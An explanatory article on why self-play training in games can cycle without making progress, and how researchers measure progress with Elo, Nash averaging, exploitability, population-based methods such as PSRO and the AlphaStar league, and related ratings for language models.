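# Cycling in competitive self-play and how to tell real progress from it

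## Why can an agent that trains against itself go round in circles?

Self-play trains an AI agent by having it compete against copies of itself. After each game, a learning algorithm adjusts the agent towards whatever won. In the simplest version, plain self-play, the opponent is always the current copy. Because the opponent gets stronger as the agent does, nobody has to collect human games or write progressively harder exercises. TD-Gammon, the first program to compete with human experts at backgammon, learned this way in the 1990s. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, later did the same.

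An agent that trains against itself can beat its latest opponent at every stage of training and still end up no better than it began. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player who switches from rock to paper, then to scissors, then back to rock beats the previous choice each time but ends up where they started.

In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. A best response is the strategy that scores highest against a given opponent or mixture of opponents. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, possibly random mixtures, from which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is for both players to choose each hand at random a third of the time. A player who does this breaks even on average against any opponent.

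Repeatedly switching to the best response need not lead to the equilibrium. Suppose a win scores 1, a loss scores −1, and the opponent throws rock 40% of the time and paper and scissors 30% each. Paper then scores 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 a round on average, rock scores zero and scissors scores −0.1. The best response is therefore to throw paper every time, which is much further from the even mixture than the opponent's strategy and loses every round to scissors. Against the even mixture, all strategies score zero on average, so a learner that reaches it has no incentive to stay.

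### Competition as a source of new problems

*Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*, a 2019 DeepMind manifesto by Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, describes cycling as an obstacle to a larger hope, that agents can keep learning new things by interacting with each other. It begins with a person alone at a 19-by-19 grid, placing black stones to surround as much territory as possible. The best solution is a line of stones along the edge, and once the player finds it, there is nothing more to learn. With a second player placing white stones, the exercise becomes Go, which has occupied people for millennia.

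Leibo and colleagues thought that much AI research was in the position of the lone player. An agent became as clever as its environment required and then stopped improving, so researchers had to keep building new environments by hand, which the paper likens to designing video games. They call this bottleneck the "problem problem". In their account, evolution avoided it because each species' innovations change the environment that other species must adapt to. For instance, early photosynthesisers produced most of the oxygen that many later organisms came to depend on.

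The same thing can happen between two learners. Suppose player two changes strategy in a way that changes player one's best response. Player one's old behaviour loses value, and player one has something new to learn. Once player one has learned it, player two has a reason to change again. Leibo and colleagues call each such change a challenge. An autocurriculum is their term for a sequence of challenges that learners create for one another as they adapt.

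They also separate choosing a strategy from executing it. An agent that decides to attack early still has to find the long sequence of elementary actions that makes up a good early attack. When one player changes strategy, the other has to learn to execute something new, and this learning can move it out of a local optimum, a solution that no small change improves. Even without experimenting on purpose, a learner that does whatever currently scores best will keep meeting new situations, because the best answer keeps changing.

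An agent that trains against itself won't necessarily keep facing new challenges. In rock-paper-scissors, the same three challenges repeat in turn forever. The agent may carry out "paper" differently from one cycle to the next, but the underlying challenge is the same, so the autocurriculum "endlessly chases its own tail".

Forgetting can also cause cycling in richer games. An agent that practises only against its latest opponent may lose the ability to beat earlier ones. If no current agent can beat an old strategy, that strategy works again, and training can lead back to it. This idea comes from research on coevolution, which breeds competing populations by mutation and selection. Nolfi and Floreano (1998), in *Co-evolving predator and prey robots*, saw simulated predators find, lose and rediscover the same kinds of hunting strategy, with no average gain over 100 generations. Samothrakis,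 Lucas and colleagues (2013), in *Coevolving Game-Playing Agents*, named cycling as one of the main reasons coevolution tends to produce mediocre solutions.

To remedy cycling, Leibo and colleagues recommend training against both the latest policy and as large and diverse a set of older policies as possible, as successful self-play systems already did.

### Grounds for optimism

Leibo and colleagues did not expect every game to behave like rock-paper-scissors. They expected an autocurriculum to approach a Nash equilibrium in games with few possible strategies, but their own example has only three strategies and need not settle. In Go and chess, where the number of strategies is finite but enormous, they wrote that self-play "really does seem to be able to continually generate novel innovations".

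Leibo and colleagues drew their evidence from DeepMind's own programs. AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without human games, rediscovered several *joseki*, the standard patterns of human expert play, and later dropped some of them for new variations. The chess openings that AlphaZero played most at certain middle stages of training had disappeared by the end. Leibo and colleagues considered this forgetting harmless, because the abandoned lines had presumably proved inferior.

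The word "presumably" is needed because a list of openings that come and go doesn't show whether the program has refuted a line or is drifting round a loop. Finding out would require playing the late version against the early version that still used the line. The manifesto also cites an analysis by Karl Tuyls and colleagues, who found cycles of strength among versions of AlphaGo and an older Go program, Zen. So Go has this problem too, even if self-play makes progress in it.

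On whether autocurricula alone could supply enough variety to solve the problem problem, the manifesto's answer is "Perhaps not". Other animals compete too, and their innovations have not piled up as human ones have. Leibo and colleagues attribute the difference to an exceptionally long cultural memory, which lets people avoid going round in circles. They sketch two feedback loops, each joining a source of challenges to a ratchet that preserves good solutions:

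- In the loop of cumulative culture, a growing population competes for limited resources, and the pressure prompts innovations. People copy what works, which lets the population grow further. A larger population is also less likely to lose a skill by accident, for example through the death of its only master artisan.
- In the loop of self-domestication, a growing population gives free-riders and aggressors more openings. Groups punish them, and over generations this selects for tolerance. Tolerance improves communication, which in turn makes the group's rules easier to enforce.

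These are hypotheses about human history, based on anthropology and models of cultural change. The manifesto lists how to establish such loops inside a computer as an open question. An archive of past opponents could at best supply the memory. It would not make the game richer. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player with a perfect memory still has only three moves to learn.

### Splitting a game into a ranking and a cycle

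In the same year another DeepMind group expressed the worry mathematically. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) treats a game as a function φ that takes two agents, v and w, and returns how well v does against w. The function is antisymmetric, meaning that φ(v, w) = −φ(w, v). A positive value is a win for v and zero is a tie. One such function is v's probability of winning minus a half, so an agent that wins 80% of its games against another scores 0.3 and its opponent scores −0.3.

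The agents here are complete players, such as neural networks with particular weights, so φ depends on how they play as well as on the rules of the game. Chess may well have a perfect strategy, but imperfect chess networks can still beat one another in a circle. If version three beats version two, version two beats version one, and version three loses to version one because it has forgotten how to beat it, then φ contains a cycle, whatever the rules.

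Plain self-play now has a short description: given the current agent, find a new one that beats it, and repeat. Balduzzi and colleagues point to the assumption hidden in this procedure, namely that an agent that beats the last version also beats all the earlier ones. The assumption holds if the game is transitive, which in their strict sense means that every result is a difference between two ratings:

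φ(v, w) = f(v) − f(w)

Here f(v) is a single number for the skill of v. Any change that improves v against one opponent raises f(v), and so improves v against every opponent. In a game of exactly this form, a fixed opponent would be enough to train against. Self-play helps when results level off as the skill gap grows, as winning probabilities do. An agent that already beats a weak opponent 99.9% of the time learns almost nothing from another win, whereas a copy of itself is always an even match.

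At the other extreme is the cyclic game, in which every agent's average result against the whole set of agents is zero, so an agent that beats some opponents must lose to others. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that every game of the kind they study is the sum of a transitive game and a cyclic game. Let f(v) be the average of φ(v, w) over all opponents w. Subtracting the transitive part, f(v) − f(w), from each result φ(v, w) leaves a game in which every agent averages zero, so the remainder is cyclic.

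Three agents are enough to see it work. Say that A beats B by 0.3, B beats C by 0.3, and C beats A by 0.1. If each agent's tie with itself counts too, the average scores are 0.07 for A, 0 for B and −0.07 for C, which gives the ranking A, B, C. Subtracting the differences leaves this:

| Match | Result | Difference in average score | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.23 |
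| B against C | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| C against A | 0.10 | −0.13 | 0.23 |

The remainder is rock-paper-scissors with a stake of about 0.23. If plain self-play starts at A, training moves to C, the only agent that beats A, even though C has the lowest average. It then moves from C to B, and from B back to A.

A game can have a cyclic part without causing training to cycle. Suppose we change one number in the table so that A beats C by 0.3. Each agent now beats everyone below it, and plain self-play would climb from C to A and stop. The averages become 0.2, 0 and −0.2, but the subtraction still leaves a small cycle of 0.1 because the results are not exact differences between ratings. Training can cycle when the cyclic part is large enough to reverse the result that the ratings predict, as it did between A and C in the original table. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*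 (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses a looser definition that considers only who beats whom, so the altered game counts as transitive. The survey concludes that plain self-play works in transitive games and can fall into cycles in the others.

In principle, the results between agents can contain many independent cycles. With m agents there are m(m−1)/2 pairings. The ratings account for m−1 independent numbers, and *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024) explains that the cyclic part has (m−1)(m−2)/2 dimensions. With three agents, there are two numbers for the ranking and one for the cycle. With a hundred agents, there are 99 for the ranking and 4,851 for the cycles. How cyclic an actual game is has to be measured.

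### The disc game

For a game with no transitive part at all, Balduzzi and colleagues use what they call the disc game, in which each agent is a point on a disc. It is easiest to follow on the rim of a disc of radius 1, where an agent is just an angle. The payoff of agent a against agent b is then

sin(angle of a − angle of b)

An agent beats everyone less than half a turn behind it and loses to everyone less than half a turn ahead, so its wins and losses cancel. With rock at 0°, paper at 120° and scissors at 240°, paper beats rock, scissors beats paper and rock beats scissors, each by 0.87. (The matrix printed in the paper and the formula expanded from it differ in sign. The sign only decides which way round the circle winning runs.)

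Suppose that each round of self-play produces an agent 60° ahead of the last:

| Agent | Angle | Against the previous agent | Against the starting agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0° | – | 0 |
| First successor | 60° | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Second successor | 120° | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Third successor | 180° | 0.87 | 0 |
| Fourth successor | 240° | 0.87 | −0.87 |
| Fifth successor | 300° | 0.87 | −0.87 |
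| Sixth successor | 360° | 0.87 | 0 |

A researcher who watched only the results against the latest opponent would see six clear wins in a row, even though the third successor ties with the starting agent, the fourth loses to it, and the sixth is identical to it.

Taking smaller steps does not stop the cycling. With steps of one degree, a lap takes 360 rounds instead of six, but each new agent still beats the one before. On the full disc, the payoff also scales with both agents' distances from the centre, so an agent at the centre ties with every opponent, which makes it the Nash equilibrium. But when an agent plays a copy of itself, the direction of fastest improvement is at right angles to the line from the centre to the agent, so training pushes it round the disc and never inwards.

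It is also not obvious that we want the agent to end up at the centre. An agent there cannot lose, but it cannot win either, whereas paper, on the rim, scores 0.87 against any opponent that always plays rock.

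## How can progress be measured when no agent is best?

In plain self-play, an agent's win rate against its current opponent doesn't measure progress, because the opponent is a copy of the agent and a symmetric game between them comes out even on average at any skill level. Results against the previous version are hardly more useful. In the disc game, each new agent beat the last one by 0.87 even though training was going round in a circle.

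The same difficulty arises when the two sides have different roles. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker et al., 2019) describes agents trained to play hide-and-seek in a simulated room with movable boxes and ramps. Hiders score 1 when no seeker can see any of them and −1 otherwise, and seekers score the opposite. After about 25 million games, the hiders began to build shelters from boxes. By about 100 million, the seekers were using ramps to jump in, and by about 110 million, the hiders were locking the ramps away. By 380 million, the seekers had learned to ride into the shelter on top of a box, and the hiders responded by locking every box before they built.

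The rewards are a poor guide to this history. The hiders' reward kept falling even after they found the defence against box-riding, probably because small teams often ran out of time to lock all the boxes. Baker and colleagues call reward an insufficient measure because it can be unclear from reward alone whether both sides are improving evenly or have stagnated. Ratings based on games against earlier versions are a better measure, but they don't show whether an agent has learned a new skill or improved an old one.

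Baker and colleagues used transfer tests to measure progress in hide-and-seek. They trained hide-and-seek networks further on five other tasks and compared them with networks that started from scratch or had first been trained in exploration for its own sake. The hide-and-seek networks learned faster and finished with higher scores on three tasks (locking a box and returning to the start, locking boxes in a hidden order, and placing boxes on marked sites), though the margins were small. They learned to build a shelter slightly more slowly than networks that started from scratch, even though hiders practise this constantly. Baker and colleagues suspect that the skills were too closely tied to the original game to reuse.

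A transfer test avoids having to choose opponents, but it measures performance on a different task. An agent could get much better at hide-and-seek without improving at counting boxes.

### Elo ratings

The usual way to summarise results between players is the Elo rating, which comes from chess. Each player has one number, and the difference between two numbers predicts the result:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

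In the Elo system, a lead of 200 points predicts a win rate of 76%, and a lead of 400 predicts 91%. After each game, a player's rating changes by the difference between the actual and predicted results, multiplied by a constant, often 16 or 32. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) shows that the ratings settle when each player's predicted total of wins equals the actual total. Elo ratings therefore reflect how many games each player won but not who beat whom.

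This means that it cannot represent a cycle. Rock, paper and scissors get equal ratings, so Elo predicts an even match between paper and rock, which paper always wins. Balduzzi and colleagues found the same failure in the cycle of Go programs mentioned earlier, which involved two versions of AlphaGo, one with its value network and one with its policy network, and Zen:

| Match | Actual win rate | Elo's prediction | With two extra numbers |
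|---|---|---|---|
| Value version against policy version | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| Policy version against Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen against value version | 60% | 42% | 55% |

Elo predicts the wrong favourite in two of the three matches. The last column uses an extension of Elo that also gives each player a position on a disc and adds a disc-game payoff to the difference in ratings. This extension predicts the right favourite in all three matches.

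Average scores and Elo ratings also depend on who is in the pool. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors pool contains a second copy of scissors. If each player meets everyone, itself included, rock averages +0.25, paper −0.25 and scissors 0. With ten copies of scissors, rock averages +0.75. Rock has not improved, but a training method that kept the highest-rated agents would favour it.

Elo can misrank players even when there are no cycles or duplicate players. *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) describes three players. The first narrowly beats both others, and the second beats the third by a wide margin. If the first player wins 55% of games against each opponent and the second wins 95% against the third, the second player's win rates add up to 1.40 and the first player's to 1.10. Elo then puts the second player about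 77 points ahead of the first and predicts that it will win 61% of their games, but it wins only 45%. A player can therefore get a higher Elo rating by beating weak players heavily than by narrowly beating everyone.

### Nash averaging

Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues proposed choosing the opponents' weights by solving a game. They start from a payoff table that holds every agent's results against every other, expressed as log-odds. Two imaginary players each pick an agent from the table, or a random mixture of agents, and receive the result of the match. At the Nash equilibrium, they pick a mixture that no agent in the table beats on average. If several mixtures qualify, the method uses the one that spreads weight most evenly across the agents. An agent's Nash average is its expected result against that mixture.

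In rock-paper-scissors with two copies of scissors, the mixture gives a third each to rock and paper and a sixth to each copy of scissors. Scissors therefore still has a third in total, and every agent scores zero against the mixture. If one agent beats all the others, the mixture consists of that agent alone, and the others are scored by how they do against it.

The method has drawbacks. Small changes in the table can shift the weights abruptly. In one of the paper's examples, as a growing transitive part is added to a cycle of three agents, the strongest agent's weight rises smoothly from a third to a half, then jumps to one. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) objects that the equilibrium may depend on only a few tasks, even when plenty of data is available. Balduzzi and colleagues themselves warn that the result is only as good as the agents and tasks in the table, and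 that users lose control of the weights.

### Comparing populations

A Nash average still gives each agent a score, and in a pure cycle every score is zero. To measure progress there, Balduzzi and colleagues, in their 2019 paper on zero-sum games, compare whole populations. Let P and Q be two populations, and let each choose a mixture of its own members to play against the other. The relative population performance of P against Q is the expected result when both choose in the best way:

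v(P, Q) = Σ pᵢ qⱼ φ(i, j)

Here φ(i, j) is the result of agent i from P against agent j from Q, the weights pᵢ and qⱼ are the two mixtures at a Nash equilibrium, and the sum runs over all pairs.

As an example, let P be {rock, paper} and Q be {rock, paper, scissors}, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss:

| P's choice | Against rock | Against paper | Against scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | +1 |
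| Paper | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Rock ⅓, paper ⅔ | +⅔ | −⅓ | −⅓ |

If P = {rock, paper} and Q = {rock, paper, scissors}, P can limit its average loss to a third of a point by playing rock a third of the time and paper two thirds. Q can guarantee an average gain of a third of a point by playing paper two thirds of the time and scissors one third, so v(P, Q) = −⅓. Two copies of P would tie, so adding scissors is worth a third of a point, even though none of the three moves is best.

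Suppose that self-play goes from rock to paper, to scissors, and back to rock, and that we save every version. Adding paper gives the saved population a score of 1 against the population before the addition. Adding scissors gives it ⅓, and adding the second rock gives it 0, whereas the win rate against the latest opponent would be 100% each time. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that adding agents never makes a population worse on this measure. However, the score measures the whole saved population, not the current agent, which is rock again.

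Two populations can tie and still differ in how well they exploit weak opponents. In the disc game, a population of rock, paper and scissors placed halfway to the rim ties with the same three placed on the rim, because an even mixture of either population breaks even against any opponent. But against an opponent that always plays the rock on the rim, the inner paper scores 0.43 and the outer paper scores 0.87.

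A poor score is not a safe reason to delete an agent, because an agent that looks dominated could always belong to a cycle that the population has only partly discovered. In a population of only rock and paper, for example, rock looks obsolete because it loses to paper and beats nothing. Once scissors is added, rock is the only strategy that beats scissors.

### Exploitability

Exploitability avoids having to choose opponents by allowing all of them. It is the average amount that a worst-case opponent wins from an agent, playing half the games in each seat. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2026), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, give the formula for a two-player zero-sum game:

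exploitability(π) = ½ [max over a of J(a, π₂) − min over b of J(π₁, b)]

J is the first player's expected score, and π₁ and π₂ are the agent's strategies as first and second player. The maximum is the highest expected score an opponent can get against the agent when the opponent moves first. The minimum is the lowest expected score an opponent can hold the agent to when the agent moves first.

A player who always throws rock has an exploitability of 1. The previous section's player, who throws rock 40% of the time and paper and scissors 30% each, has an exploitability of 0.1, and the even mixture has 0. An agent with zero exploitability plays a Nash equilibrium, and no opponent can do better than tie with it on average. The best mixture of {rock, paper} has an exploitability of ⅓, which is also the population's loss to {rock, paper, scissors}. In a symmetric game, the exploitability of a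 population's best mixture equals the population's loss to one that contains every possible strategy.

Tests against saved versions take much less computation, and they catch simple cycles. In the disc game, a match between the third successor and the starting agent would have ended in a tie. But these tests cannot reveal a weakness that no earlier version could exploit.

Opponents from outside the training run are a stronger check. *Emergent Coordination Through Competition* (2019), a study of simulated football, chose a fixed set of evaluation teams by applying Nash averaging to ten teams from different training schemes. Three teams received weight, and their results did not form a ranking. If only one of them had been kept, the assessment of a new team could have depended on which one it was. A loss to any opponent proves that an agent is exploitable, but an agent that beats the whole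 set may still lose to a strategy outside it.

Exact exploitability is rarely available for large games, because computing it requires finding the best possible reply in every situation the opponent could face. Hidden information multiplies those situations. In a version of noughts and crosses where players cannot see each other's moves, there are about 6 million combinations of what a player may have seen and done. For a comparison of training methods described in a later section, Rudolph and colleagues wrote code that computes exact exploitability for this game and four others, the largest with 27 million such combinations, in under two minutes each. Earlier researchers mostly measured exploitability in toy games or played their agents against each other in large ones. Rudolph and colleagues consider head-to-head results unsatisfactory, because cycles make them hard to interpret and different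 papers use different opponents.

For games such as StarCraft II, researchers can train an opponent specifically to beat the agent. The amount this opponent wins is a lower bound on the agent's exploitability. If the opponent fails, it may have been trained badly, so the agent could still be exploitable.

Low exploitability is also an incomplete measure of progress, because an agent that cannot lose may be unable to win, like the one at the centre of the disc game. Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues (2023) built a benchmark around repeated rock-paper-scissors against 43 programs from past tournaments, and scored agents on both average winnings and exploitability.

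### Ratings for language models

The same questions now arise in ranking language models. On the Chatbot Arena website, users submit prompts and judge which of two models answered better, and the site turns the votes into Elo-style ratings. Like the extra copies of scissors, a popular kind of prompt can raise the rating of every model that does well on it.

Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, simulated developers trying to maximise a rating by always choosing the highest-scoring candidate as the next model. Under Elo, successive models specialised in the skill that the prompts tested most, at the expense of the others, whereas under ratings taken from a game-theoretic equilibrium they improved across skills.

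Liu and colleagues treat evaluation as a game with three players. One picks a prompt and scores by separating the models. The other two, the "king" and the "rebel", each pick a model and try to give the better answer. A model's rating is what the king would gain or lose by switching to it at equilibrium. A three-player game can have many equilibria, and the standard rule is to choose the one that spreads play most evenly across the options. That rule fails here because ten copies of a prompt would count as ten options, so they measure evenness in a way that counts copies as one.

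They tested the ratings on arena-hard, a set of 500 prompts chosen to separate strong models, using answers from 17 models. One of these, Gemini 1.5 Pro, also acted as judge. They then added redundant copies of prompts on which Gemini 1.5 Pro did badly. With 250 copies, it fell from first place to well down the Elo ranking. Under the equilibrium ratings, it stayed first even with 500 copies. The judge may have favoured its own answers, so the experiment doesn't show which model was best, but it does show that the equilibrium ratings withstood redundant prompts that changed the Elo ranking. The guarantee covers only exact copies, although near-copies had little effect.

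*Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gets around the problem of choosing an equilibrium. It uses coarse correlated equilibria, in which a coordinator randomly selects a combination of choices for all players, and no player would gain on average by committing to a fixed choice instead. A strategy's rating is the expected change in score from switching to it. The algorithm finds the equilibrium that makes the largest such change as small as possible, fixes that value, and repeats for the remaining strategies. This always produces a single set of ratings, for any number of players, and adding copies of a strategy does not change them.

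Marris and colleagues applied the method to LiveBench, which covers 18 tasks. Four models tied for first place, each with its own strength. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was strong at generating code, for example, and Gemini 1.5 Pro at summarising. A plain average ranks such models, but the ranking depends on how many tasks of each kind the benchmark happens to contain.

Ignoring repetition is not always right, however. If thousands of people ask a model for the same kind of help, the repetition may show what matters to them. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* criticises Nash averaging because a method that ignores copies of a task cannot give important tasks more weight. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their approach to prompts runs against the spirit of voting theory, where every vote counts. An evaluator can count repetition to learn how well a model serves its present users, or ignore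 it to find weaknesses that the present mix of prompts hides.

### How much the choice of opponents can matter

A 2026 preprint, *Population-dependent agent performance in non-transitive games*, measures how much agents' rankings depend on the pool of opponents in repeated rock-paper-scissors. Deng, Xu and colleagues ran a tournament ten times, with 54 agents of 18 types playing 500-round matches. The agents ranged from fixed rules to small neural networks that predict the opponent's next move. The ranking of the 18 types had a correlation of 0.65 with the ranking from a separate pool of 19 agents, where 1 would mean the same order. A recurrent network, which processes the moves in sequence, came first in the larger pool, and a reinforcement learner came first in the smaller one.

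In the small pool they also counted 177 three-way cycles. That is a lot, since 18 types form only 816 trios, and about 204 of those would be cyclic if a coin toss decided every result. But many of the cycles are weak. Outside the ten strongest, each contains at least one win by fewer than 16 points over 500 rounds, and luck alone typically shifts the ten-run average between two random players by about 6, so some of the 177 may be noise.

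The rank of the player that throws at random also depends on the measure. It has zero exploitability, but it finished seventh of 18 on average score in the small pool because it cannot take advantage of predictable opponents. When Deng and colleagues reanalysed the same results with α-Rank, which models how strategies would spread through an evolving population, the random player came first.

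## Does training against a population of opponents stop the cycling?

The simplest way to use old opponents is fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951. In each round, a player counts how often the opponent has made each move so far and plays the best response to that record. In the self-play form, an agent trains against all its saved versions equally often.

Suppose an agent starts with rock, then always plays the best response to the record of its own past throws. Paper is the best response to one rock, and also to one rock and one paper, so the agent throws paper twice. Scissors then scores as well as paper. If the agent breaks ties by switching to the new hand, it throws scissors three times, then rock three times, then paper three times, and so on. The agent keeps cycling, but its record evens out. After 96 rounds the record contains 31 rocks, 32 papers and 33 scissors,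 and the best response to that mixture gains only about 0.01 a round.

In any two-player zero-sum game with finitely many strategies, the mixture of all versions trained so far approaches a Nash equilibrium. Only the mixture becomes hard to exploit, however. The newest agent in the example always throws the same move and loses every round to the move that beats it, so a user who wants play that is hard to exploit has to keep the old versions and choose among them at random.

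### Choosing opponents from a payoff table

An even mixture gives a hopeless early version as much weight as a strong recent one. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, describe a more general procedure called policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which can weight opponents in any way:

1. Start with one agent for each player, usually one that acts at random.
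2. Play the saved agents against each other and enter the average results in a payoff table.
3. Solve the table for a mixture of saved agents, for example its Nash equilibrium.
4. Train a new agent by reinforcement learning against opponents drawn from that mixture. The opponents do not learn during this step.
5. Add the new agent to the population and return to step 2.

In rock-paper-scissors, if PSRO starts with a population of only rock, it adds paper. The equilibrium between rock and paper is to always play paper, so it adds scissors next. Plain self-play would make the same choices up to this point but then return to rock. PSRO instead computes the equilibrium of all three, which is to play each equally often, and finds that no response beats it.

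Lanctot and colleagues show that several older methods differ from PSRO only in the mixture they choose at step 3:

| Training opponents | Method |
|---|---|
| Only the opponent that is currently learning | Independent reinforcement learning |
| Only the latest saved agent | Iterated best response |
| All saved agents equally | Fictitious play |
| Saved agents in Nash proportions | Double oracle |

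The double oracle method always reaches an equilibrium in a finite two-player game if it uses exact best responses. In the worst case it has to add every strategy first, as in rock-paper-scissors, though there is evidence that the equilibria of many larger games need relatively few strategies. Reinforcement learning finds only approximate best responses, so the guarantee does not directly apply.

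An agent that trains only against the Nash equilibrium mixture never meets the opponents outside it, and may play badly against them. Lanctot and colleagues therefore gave every saved agent at least a small share of the games.

The procedure also takes a lot of computation. With ten saved agents per player, the payoff table has 100 entries for two players and 10,000 for four. Each new agent may also have to relearn basic skills. To save time, Lanctot and colleagues built a version that trains a fixed number of agents in parallel against slightly outdated copies of one another, which makes it less exact. The next section covers later experiments in which PSRO did poorly.

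### Training on strengths instead of weaknesses

PSRO with Nash proportions can stop too early if the aim is to exploit weak opponents as well as to avoid losing. Suppose the population in the disc game is rock, paper and scissors, each placed halfway from the centre to the rim. Their Nash mixture is equivalent to the equilibrium strategy at the centre. No new agent can beat that mixture, so training ends, even though the three agents would win more from a predictable opponent if they were on the rim.

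Balduzzi and colleagues proposed a "rectified" version to keep such a population growing. It trains a successor to each agent that has positive weight in the Nash mixture. Each successor trains only against the members of the mixture that its parent beats or ties with, in proportion to their Nash weights. For example, rock's successor trains against scissors but not against paper.

In the disc game, training rock against paper, which beats it, makes the population less varied, although this may seem more sensible than training it against scissors. An agent improves fastest against an opponent by moving in the direction a quarter turn ahead of that opponent. Suppose rock is at 0°, 0.5 from the centre, and takes a step of 0.1. Training against scissors, at 240°, moves it towards 330°, which is mostly outwards, and it ends up 0.59 from the centre. Training against paper, at 120°, moves it towards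 210°, which is mostly inwards, and it ends up 0.42 from the centre. The same happens to paper and scissors, so training on strengths spreads the three apart and training on weaknesses draws them together.

Balduzzi and colleagues prove that the rectified method trains for what they call effective diversity:

diversity = Σ pᵢ pⱼ max(φ(i, j), 0)

Here pᵢ and pⱼ are the Nash weights of agents i and j, and φ(i, j) is the result of i against j. Only wins between agents in the mixture count, so differences between networks that don't change any result add nothing. The diversity is 0.07 for the three agents halfway to the rim and 0.29 for the three on the rim. It is zero if one agent beats all the others.

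The method fails when every agent has a weakness that no other agent shares. Training then finds an exploit for each weakness, and the population fills up with specialists that are useless against any other opponent.

Balduzzi and colleagues tested the method on two games with many cycles. In Colonel Blotto, each player secretly divides 10 coins among 3 areas. Whoever puts more coins on an area wins it, and whoever wins more areas wins the game. A split of (5, 5, 0) beats (4, 1, 5), which beats (6, 0, 4), which beats (5, 5, 0). In differentiable Lotto, each agent places servers on a plane to attract nine randomly placed customers. The score changes smoothly as the servers move, so an agent can learn by following the gradient.

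Each method trained for the same number of steps, and the results were compared by relative population performance. The rectified method beat the alternatives in both games across a wide range of budgets. Training against the Nash mixture did about as well as training against an even mixture, and self-play did worst.

However, the comparison used only the last self-play agent but whole populations from the other methods. When Balduzzi and colleagues kept every agent that self-play had produced, self-play still came last in Lotto, though by a smaller margin, but in Blotto it slightly beat training against either the Nash or the even mixture. So in Blotto, much of those two methods' advantage came from keeping old agents rather than training against them. The budget also excluded the computation used to fill the payoff table, which self-play does not need for training.

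### The AlphaStar league

The video game StarCraft II is a much larger test. Two players gather resources, build armies and try to destroy each other's buildings, and each sees only what their own units can see. Many unit types counter one another as in rock-paper-scissors. DeepMind's blog post on its StarCraft program, *AlphaStar* (2019), reports that even fictitious self-play did not produce strong agents.

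Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, describe the training population that DeepMind used instead, which they call the league. All its agents started as copies of networks that had learned to imitate human games. The league regularly saved frozen copies of them as "players" for others to train against. It had three types of agent:

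- **Main agents** are the ones meant to be strong against everyone. They played 35% of their games against current main agents and 50% against all saved players. The other 15% went to earlier main agents that they could no longer beat and to saved main exploiters. If there were no such opponents, these games went to self-play. Main agents never reset.
- **Main exploiters** look for weaknesses in the current main agents. When they won less than 20% of these games, they practised against older main agents too. The league saved an exploiter once it beat all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or after a time limit, and then reset it to the human-imitating network.
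- **League exploiters** look for strategies that nobody in the league can handle. They trained against all saved players. The league saved them once they beat every player in more than 70% of games, or after a time limit, with a 25% chance of a reset each time.

The resets made exploiters search for new weaknesses instead of getting better at exploiting old ones. Each of the game's three races, which have different units and buildings, had one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters, for a total of 12 learners. Each learner trained for 44 days on 32 of Google's specialised AI chips, and together they produced almost 900 saved players.

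Under fictitious play, an agent would waste many games on players that it nearly always beats. Vinyals and colleagues instead chose opponents according to how often the agent beat them. If x is the agent's probability of beating opponent B, the chance of drawing B is

f(x) / (the sum of f over all candidate opponents)

They used two versions of f:

- f(x) = (1 − x)^p, which favours the hardest opponents. A larger p favours them more strongly.
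- f(x) = x(1 − x), which favours opponents near the agent's own level.

Suppose that there are three saved players, which the agent beats 90%, 50% and 10% of the time, and that p = 2. The first version gives them weights of 0.01, 0.25 and 0.81. Dividing each by their sum, 1.07, gives the shares in the third column:

| Agent's win rate | Even mixture | (1 − x)² | x(1 − x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 33% | 1% | 21% |
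| 50% | 33% | 23% | 58% |
| 10% | 33% | 76% | 21% |

The first version was the default. Main exploiters and struggling main agents used the second, because an agent learns little from losing every game to a much stronger opponent.

The weighting matters most when few of the saved players can exploit the agent. Suppose the agent wins 95% of its games against each of 899 saved players but only 5% against one other. An even mixture would give that one player about 0.1% of the games, so the agent could keep losing to it and still have a high average win rate. Weighting each player by (1 − x)², where x is the agent's win rate against that player, raises the share to about 29%.

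Main agents therefore trained mostly on their weaknesses, the opposite of what Balduzzi and colleagues advise. But the rectified method is meant to build a varied population, while the league is meant to make a few agents hard to beat and leaves much of the variety to the exploiters.

### Which parts of the league mattered

Vinyals and colleagues compared ways of choosing opponents in a smaller experiment with one map, one race and no exploiters. They measured Elo against a separate set of test agents. They measured forgetting by the agent's win rate against the past version it did worst against, averaged over training.

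| Training opponents | Elo | Lowest win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| Even mixture of past players (fictitious play) | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past players, weighted by difficulty | 1,273 | 70% |
| Current agent only (self-play) | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half self-play, half weighted past players | 1,540 | 71% |

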